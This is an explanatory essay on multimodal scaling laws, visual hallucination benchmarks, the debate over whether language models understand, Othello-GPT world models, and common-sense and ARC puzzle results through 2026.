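Most developers start with a finished language model and attach a vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images. A small connecting layer converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process, and the developer then trains the combination on images and text. This reuses expensive earlier training, but it also means the model has learned from text that chickens have two legs before it is trained on a picture of one.

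Native multimodal models instead train on all kinds of data from the start. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 of them, with up to 4 billion active parameters, to find out whether a separate vision encoder helps. With the same amount of compute, models with and without an encoder reached about the same loss. Those without one did slightly better at small compute budgets and needed fewer parameters. Every model started from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show whether a developer that already has a good language model should discard it.

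The loss of these native models was proportional to C^(−0.049), where C is training computation, so ten times the computation lowered it by about 11% on average. The exponent for GPT-3, which trained only on text, was −0.048. A company can therefore forecast a native model's loss in much the same way as a text model's. The reduction varied by type of data, though, with ten times the computation lowering the loss by 13% on image captions and 9% on plain text.

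### When kinds of data compete

Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to know when two kinds of data help each other and when they compete for the model's capacity. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including speech, code and molecules, and fitted this law to pairs of them:

loss = average of the two separate losses − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

S is the most that combining the two kinds of data can reduce the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the combined number of tokens. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the two kinds of data, which shrinks as the model and dataset grow. Suppose S is 0.10 and competition adds 0.15. The mixed model's loss is then 0.05 higher than the average loss of two separate models. If a larger model and dataset halve the added loss to 0.075, the mixed model's loss is 0.025 lower than the average.

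"Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models" used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to predict that speech and text would stop competing at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters, later trained on 50 billion tokens, did better than separate speech and text models. The forecast came true, though for only one pair of data types.

More recent work suggests that images themselves cause little of the competition. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. The model with added video predicted web text slightly better than the text-only model. The model with added captioned images predicted it worst, probably because captions are worded differently from ordinary text. All the models trained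 on mixed data did slightly worse than the text-only model on a second collection of text, which was less like the training data.

Training on text helped models with images more than the reverse. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved the images a model generated. General data also helped with specialised visual tasks. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images answered such questions better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

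Larger models also need more visual data relative to text. Tong and colleagues calculate that the ideal ratio of visual to text data rises 51-fold between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, though this is a long extrapolation from small models. They also found that designs which route each token to a few specialised parts of the network narrow the gap between visual and text data needs.

These laws include how much of each kind of data a model gets, but not how much of it comes in matching pairs, such as a photograph with its description. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) tested whether pairing matters by giving a small network an image of four digits and a recording of four spoken digits. The network had to give four answers. One was in the image, one in the recording and one in both. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of one digit from the image and one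 from the recording, so neither source alone gave any clue to it.

Once the network had enough pairs to learn from, extra unpaired images and recordings helped with the first three answers, but never with the sum. The network did no better than chance on the sum until it had about 2,900 different pairs and had trained on about 40,000 in total, counting repeats. Someone extrapolating from smaller datasets would have predicted no progress. The thresholds won't carry over to large models, but the result suggests that a developer with plenty of unlabelled video could still lack the data that teaches a model to combine visual information with text.

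### Does seeing help with text?

Some researchers expect visual training to improve reasoning in general, because they think text leaves out much of the physical world. To test this, they have to keep the text the same and change only the visual data.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion tokens of image data. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same with any amount of image data. But the models trained with images did better on text-only questions about mazes and maps, and their advantage grew with model size up to 3 billion active parameters, the largest size tested. This advantage is unlikely to come from extra training in general, which should have raised the average too. The researchers also estimate that a mixed model needs 5% to 17% more total computation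 to match a text-only model's loss on text.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, gave existing models the same scientific PDFs in two forms. Some models trained on text that software had extracted from the pages. Others trained on pictures of the pages and learned to predict the next patch. All the models then had identical fine-tuning and took text-only tests. These are the results for Qwen 3.5, a model from Alibaba:

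| Test | No extra documents | Extracted text | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.8% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.3% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.6% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14.4% | 15.7% | 16.7% |

Page images beat extracted text on every test, but by no more than about 3 points. On GPQA, half of the lead came from the extracted text making the model worse. The advantage was largest on material full of figures, equations and tables, and disappeared on mostly textual material. The simplest explanation is that text extraction loses information that page images keep. Keeping that information helps with knowledge but doesn't necessarily improve reasoning. Zhang and colleagues give a similar reason for the small gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which they say is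 hard mainly because its questions take many steps.

The page images also took fewer tokens than the extracted text, about 20 billion compared with 80 billion, partly because the researchers dropped empty parts of the page.

### Answers from expectation

A model can hallucinate about an image by inventing an object, giving a real object the wrong properties, or getting the relation between two objects wrong. *Mirage Probes* (2026) lists tests for each kind. One of them, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. A model could get many of these right by guessing from the type of scene, since a kitchen usually has a sink. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) describes how accuracy on visual benchmarks can stay stable after researchers remove the relevant part of the image.

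In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, VLMBias, on which a model will be wrong if it answers from what it expects to see. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked models to count the legs or stripes. The benchmark also includes flags, chessboards, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

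Five leading models from the first half of 2025 counted perfectly in unaltered pictures but averaged 17% accuracy on altered ones. The best, o4-mini, scored 20%. They averaged 2% on pictures of animals with an extra leg. In about 76% of all answers, the models gave the expected number instead of the one in the picture. GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models Vo and colleagues tested, had similar problems. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

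The models' errors seem to have come mainly from the language side overriding the visual information. A simple classifier that used only the output of vision encoders got the leg counts right 95% of the time, so the information was available. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%. In two families of downloadable models, the larger versions tended to do worse.

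In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details, including car licence plates and brain nodules, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, its diagnoses included many heart attacks and melanomas. A patient whose photo fails to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis from a model that has seen no image.

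On six visual benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Random guessing accounts for some of that accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with the images would keep 63% of its score by guessing. But the questions also contain hidden clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

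### Visual work in 2026

Models have improved much more than slightly on tasks where the answer is harder to guess without looking. In ScreenSpot-Pro, a model must find a specific item in a screenshot of professional software. OpenAI reports scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which made about two-thirds fewer errors than Sol. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Sol scored 83.3% and Astra 95.9%. The largest jump was in reading sheet music for string quartets, from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1.

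Better vision also makes models more useful as agents. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark in which a model operates a computer through its screen, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

OpenAI changed Astra's pretraining and reinforcement learning at the same time, so we can't tell how much visual data contributed to these results. We also can't tell from them whether Astra would detect a fifth leg on a puma, because screenshots of ordinary software rarely show anything unexpected.

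### Will multimodal data improve all three abilities?

The evidence is uneven for forecasts that multimodal data will improve context length and reasoning and reduce hallucination all at once. The effect on context length depends on the material. Agents that watch a screen all day give companies a reason to sell context windows longer than a million tokens, while reading documents as images might let existing windows hold more text.

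The best evidence of transfer to reasoning is the result on mazes and maps, where the benefit of image data grew with model size. The models tested were far smaller than the leading ones, so the effect could be larger at full scale. But average text scores didn't change at any size Wu and colleagues tested, which makes a large general gain unlikely.

The case is weakest for hallucination. None of these experiments showed that visual training reduces false statements about text, and models that process images can make mistakes that text-only models can't. Targeted training looks more promising. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36% on VLMBias, about twice the score of the leading general models.

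Tong and colleagues also argue that good text is running out while video remains plentiful. Video may well keep visual abilities improving for years. But in their experiment, doubling the training data by adding video, while leaving the text unchanged, barely affected how well the model predicted text. So if a shortage of text slows progress in reasoning, video may not make up for it.

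## What would it mean for a language model to understand?

People who say that language models don't really understand can mean three things. They may mean that a model has no inner understanding, whatever it does. They may mean that it lacks a reliable model of the world, such as a record of where each piece is in a chess game. Or they may mean that models will keep failing at tasks people find easy.

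| Claim | What could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| No inner understanding | No test result |
| No reliable world model | An internal record that the model updates and uses, even in unfamiliar situations |
| Lasting failure at easy tasks | Success at tasks the critic named in advance |

We cannot forecast a model's capabilities from the claim about inner understanding. A model could diagnose patients for ten years without an error, and someone could still hold, without contradiction, that it understood nothing about medicine.

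*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing. In it, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question didn't define "non-trivial", so two researchers could give opposite answers and still agree on every forecast about performance.

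### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the link between words and the speaker's intention, which is about something outside language. Understanding a sentence means working out that intention from the words. They argue that a language model learns only from form (the text itself), and that form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the link. They conclude that such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

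They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

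This is a prediction about performance, and Bender and Koller tested it in 2020 on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Given a plea for help against a bear, GPT-2 produced the advice to punch the bear and run to the store. It also completed "Three plus five equals" with answers such as seven and ten, and Bender and Koller argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. That forecast failed the same year, when the largest version of GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, could usually add three-digit numbers.

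The argument also doesn't cover today's leading models, which learn from more than text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from images paired with words. They make a similar concession about unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, provided the learner can interpret the tests. Reinforcement learning that runs a model's code and checks the result similarly links a program to what it does.

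Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows how a claim about performance can turn into one about inner understanding. Suppose a model trained on unconnected texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on matching translations. They say this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If a critic can respond this way to success at any task, no performance can settle whether a model understands.

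*Language writ large*, a 2025 restatement of the case for grounding words in the senses, holds that models completely lack a sensory connection to the things words refer to. It does not predict that they will fail, and suggests that regularities in human language at large scale help them perform well anyway.

### Marcus on symbols and world models

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) also starts from GPT-2's mistakes. Given a story about clothes left uncollected at a dry cleaner's, GPT-2 placed them "at my mom's house". Given six frogs on a log, of which two left before three more joined, it gave the new total as seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but in Marcus's view GPT-2 had no internal model of the situation to update.

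Marcus argues that reliable reasoning about new situations requires such a model, and that building one requires symbols, in particular variables that can take any value and operations that treat every value alike. He also argues that ordinary neural networks don't acquire these variables and operations just by training on more data. He concludes that developers need hybrids of neural networks and symbolic software.

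A small experiment illustrates the third premise. A simple network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, so they all end in 0. Given 1111, it returns 1110, because it has learned that the last digit is always 0. A person would infer the rule "copy the input" and apply it to the last digit too.

Marcus forecast that systems without detailed internal models "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right and failing unpredictably elsewhere. Because the forecast is conditional, better performance could mean that newer systems had developed internal models, or that they didn't need them. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* pointed out that later versions of GPT quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus replied that the systems still lacked cognitive models, and credited the improvement mainly to larger datasets. He may have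 been right, but a list of errors that newer systems no longer make can't establish either claim.

Chess is a better test because positions soon become too varied to memorise, so a model that keeps no record of the board should get lost in the middle of a game. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (Marcus, June 2025) defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. But OpenAI has since replaced o3, so these examples support a claim only about the models of 2025.

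Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic software make Marcus's position harder to test. In October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's new mathematical results could be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no value outside mathematics. OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure, so his doubt was reasonable. But a language model that uses Lean is already a hybrid. A forecast based on Marcus's argument therefore has to specify which tools the model may use, or both success and failure could seem to confirm the argument.

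### LeCun on the limits of text

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, regards language models as a dead end and left Meta to build world models at the startup AMI. Browning and LeCun set out the main argument in *AI and the limits of language* (2022). They argue that language captures only a small part of human knowledge and that a system trained on language can't learn the rest, so such a system will never approach human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe".

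LeCun supports this with a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported again in November. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB = 115 terabytes

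A small child has therefore taken in about as much raw data as the largest language models. But counting bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn from them, since an hour spent looking at a bedroom wall counts for as much as an hour of watching people cook. Marcus noted in 2020 that blind children develop rich internal models without any visual input. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers that they get the data through touch.

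The calculation concerns training on text alone, and leading models also train on images, but LeCun's broader argument could still apply to them. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but argued that most of the real world is much harder to predict. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports LeCun's evidence: there are no fully self-driving cars, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, and no robots that can do a task without training for it. In slides from two years earlier, LeCun (2024) put the teenager's practice at 20 hours. Both figures leave out the 17 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move, though LeCun would say this earlier learning is what machines lack.

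On this view, AI should advance quickly in mathematics and slowly in physical work, so even spectacular proofs are consistent with it. A robot that ran on a language model and learned new household jobs from a few demonstrations would be evidence against the view.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim to have shown that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would be evidence against relying on size, but it wouldn't show that language models have no picture of the world, only that the larger model's is worse.

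### Chollet on skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet's other premise is that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills. It follows that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn many new skills. In simplified form, the credit a system earns for learning a task is

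difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level in a new card game, one after 50 practice hands and the other after 5 million. An ordinary benchmark would give them the same score, but Chollet would rate the first far higher.

Chollet's definition suggests that models should do much worse on tasks their developers couldn't prepare for, though it doesn't imply that they will fail at any particular task. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this. Even a proof of a famous conjecture wouldn't settle the question. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. No model could have copied such a proof from its training data, but models get enormous amounts of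 practice in mathematics, so it wouldn't show that they could learn an unrelated skill quickly.

One objection is that the definition is too narrow in practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* gives this worry some support, because their program solves some of the puzzles without a neural network. Combining their program with a neural one worked better than using either alone, which also supports Marcus. Another objection is that efficiency matters little to someone who only wants a theorem proved, and Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when the task itself is the goal.

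### Meaning from relations between words

Some defenders of language models reject Bender and Koller's second premise. In the view that Mitchell and Krakauer describe, meaning "arises from conceptual role", or how a concept relates to others. Someone who knows that an aunt is a parent's sister, and can draw all the right conclusions, knows most of what "aunt" means without having met one. A model can learn such relations from text.

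This works better for "aunt" or "mortgage" than for "tickle", Mitchell and Krakauer's example of a word that people connect to a sensation. *The Singleton Fallacy* responds that there are many kinds of understanding, and that language models acquire a structural one. It puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, but concedes that the debate has little or no practical relevance. A forecaster can agree, because people on both sides could expect the same performance from a model.

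### A board inside a network

Othello-GPT provides more direct evidence about world models. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap, so a disc can change colour many times. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from 20 million games. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

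*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the result with an eavesdropper much like the octopus. The eavesdropper overhears two players calling out their moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The players then find that it has been arranging two kinds of seeds in a grid that shows the current position.

To look for such a grid in the network, the researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the board, but they were fairly complex, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a complex probe might work out the board by itself instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe was enough if it labelled discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

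A probe could also score well without any record of flips, since many discs keep their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probe with a baseline that ignores flips, using

share recovered = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

If the baseline were 80% and the maximum 100%, a probe with 95% accuracy would recover three-quarters of the difference. The actual probe was 99% accurate and recovered 92% of the difference between the actual baseline and maximum, so the network tracks flips.

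The network also uses this board. When researchers edited the internal position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network first updates the board and then computes the legal moves.

Othello-GPT's internal board may even resemble the symbols Marcus asked for. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) treated squares and colours as separate concepts and found shared structure in how the network represents them, though nobody had built such a structure into it. Tensor products are a formal way to bind variables to values, and in 2020 Marcus called a system that used them a promising hybrid.

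These results refute the general claim that a network can't build a world model by learning to predict the next token. In 2025 Marcus called Othello the only solid result of this kind. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar evidence from chess, but its models were trained on the game, so it doesn't explain away ChatGPT's illegal moves. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work that found representations of geography and time in Llama 2, a general language model from 2023. Such representations are still far from a running record of who knows what in a story. Othello-GPT would also need retraining to play on a larger board, which Marcus gives as an example of a system that isn't robust. A person could start playing on the larger board at once.

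The evidence matters less to Bender and Koller's argument. Othello-GPT has never encountered a real disc, so they could say that its internal representation of the board still has no link to anything outside the moves. But the evidence does weaken their claim that an octopus that hasn't learned meaning would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies.

### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

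In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say they will reconsider their view of AI when it achieves something dramatic, then choose a new condition once it does. His complaint applies to anyone who said they were waiting for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem and now dismisses it.

Chollet's 2019 paper rejects skill at any single task as proof of intelligence. He explains that people who play chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it, while a chess program may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers.

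Critics are also sometimes right to discount a success. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early Google language model, came close to human accuracy on a test of reasoning about arguments. BERT could get many of the answers from clues such as the word "not", and when researchers removed these clues, it did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that any test might contain clues too subtle for people to notice. But if critics can explain every success this way without finding the clues, test scores are no longer evidence for either side. Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to call such patterns "spurious" if they worked as well as human understanding.

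*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* proposes that understanding is a matter of degree and can be tested through behaviour, which would make forecasting easier. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that by the end of 2027 a leading model will read the rules of a newly invented board game and play 100 games without tools or illegal moves. Frequent illegal moves would support Marcus, and needing thousands of practice games would count against the model on Chollet's definition. Playing without illegal moves wouldn't refute Bender and Koller, who allow that a model might translate accurately without understanding either language.

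## Do models still fail at common sense and unfamiliar problems?

The leading models now do about as well as people on short everyday questions that they failed two years ago. They also score near the maximum on the puzzles that Chollet designed to resist memorisation. They still fail at long sequences of steps and complicated games, but in harder cases than before. Little has changed in household robotics, and nobody has shown that a model can write a prize-winning book.

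### Failures that vanished

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 as a test of common sense. To answer each question, a program must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If only "big" is changed to "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Levesque and colleagues therefore thought that a program couldn't succeed by counting which words tend to occur together, and would have to know something about objects and containers. In a 2016 contest based on pronouns like these, the best program got 58% right.

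Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that such questions still contained accidental clues. In 2019 they built WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 similar questions, and used an algorithm to discard those that a simple program could answer from word associations. One WinoGrande question says that Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school, and asks who "he" is. The best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. After training on WinoGrande, the same model scored 90% on the original challenge.

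GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, and developers have since mostly stopped reporting scores on the test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and others, accepted that models had beaten the original challenge but denied that this showed common sense.

LeCun made a bolder forecast in a January 2022 podcast interview. He believed that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could reason about such situations just a year after the interview. Nearly all of GPT-4's training data predated the interview, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answer from it. The forecast was wrong about what chatbots would be able to answer, but LeCun could still argue that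 text alone can't teach this, because GPT-4 could also process images.

SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions, stayed difficult for models for longer. In one question, Beth puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg fries, and the model has to work out how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The numbers given imply that 20 cubes went in, but the right answer is zero because they melt.

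Guessing among SimpleBench's six options would score about 17%. On the November 2025 leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, GPT-4o scored 17.8% and its smaller version 10.7%, so the wrong options were attracting the models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4%. A September copy of the leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit, *SimpleBench* (2026), lists 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 83.7% for people.

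The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 89%. The leading models have therefore caught up with people on this test, but the human sample is too small to show that they are ahead.

### Irrelevant details and long solutions

Apple researchers found two other weaknesses, which later models show mainly in harder cases. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school maths problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of the test. A model that understood the problems should do equally well on all 50. Some small models scored 12 to 15 points higher on their best version than on their worst.

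That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right takes 50 tests of 100 questions each, its best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points through luck alone.

In a more convincing experiment from the study, the researchers added details that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini and by 17.5 for o1-preview. A student might make the same mistake, since maths problems seldom include irrelevant details, but that wouldn't explain why the drop varied so much between models.

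All of those models are now obsolete. SimpleBench offers some evidence about newer ones, because questions like the one about ice cubes also contain distracting details. Scores on it have doubled since o1-preview. In Chroma's 2025 tests, distracting sentences did the most harm in long texts.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did well on small puzzles but solved none beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

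Critics replied that the models had run out of space. The models had to list every move, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The table below assumes 10 tokens per move, and its last column assumes that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
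| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0% |

The space limit can explain failures at 13 disks or more, but not at 10. Small errors can explain a sharp fall in accuracy with fewer disks, even if the models' skill at each move stays the same. They don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

Critics also noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, and the study counted failure on these puzzles against the models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, even though it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. Familiarity is a likely reason, since the web contains far more solutions to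 the Tower of Hanoi than to River Crossing.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests on the two most disputed puzzles, and its results partly supported both sides. Reasoning models easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the test included only solvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the moves in stages.

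A few months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It asked a small model for one move at a time and used votes among repeated answers to remove errors. Because the researchers had split up the task and supplied the strategy, the result shows that developers can work around the weakness, but not that the model no longer had it.

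Newer models can write such workarounds themselves. When GPT-6 Astra had access to a programming tool in a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. This is enough if the goal is to solve the puzzle, but it doesn't show whether a model can follow a long procedure unaided.

### Three generations of ARC puzzles

Chollet's first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each a "before" and an "after" linked by a hidden rule such as "fill every closed shape with yellow". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square correct. Because each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old puzzles is of limited use. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and an early version of o3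 reached 87.5% that December using a very large amount of test-time compute.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses rules that interact or depend on context. In December 2025 the best commercial model had 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. OpenAI reports these scores:

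| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 17.8% | 99.9% |

Some comparisons give humans 100% on ARC-AGI-2 because at least two people solved each puzzle. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that different people solved different puzzles, and that on puzzles with several test grids, solving one grid was enough to count. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% alone on the puzzles used to rank models. Astra's 95.0% might therefore be higher than most people would score.

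The ARC-AGI-3 comparison needs more care because OpenAI changed two settings for Astra, which it says in a footnote was to match real use better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both set-ups. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward. It reached 99.9% in the other, which preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and used compaction for long games.

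Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features at the lowest effort setting, "none", but only 62.7% without them at maximum effort. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with humans, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while the lower one is fairer for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's footnote mentions the changed settings only for Astra, so the like-for-like improvement over Sol may be from 17.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports only this smaller jump, though it calls the jump enormous.

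Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on both finishing levels and using few actions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The baseline was originally the second-best person's result, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck. With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This result refuted ARC Prize's prediction that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI.

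Astra also wrote its notes in an invented shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These notes look a lot like the explicit, updatable model of a situation that Marcus considers necessary for reliable reasoning. But the games are simpler than most real situations, because their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

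### Learning a game through practice

Models can also solve problems that no person has solved. For more than a decade, mathematicians could prove only that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. But this result, like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is little evidence of how fast a model can learn an activity it has never practised.

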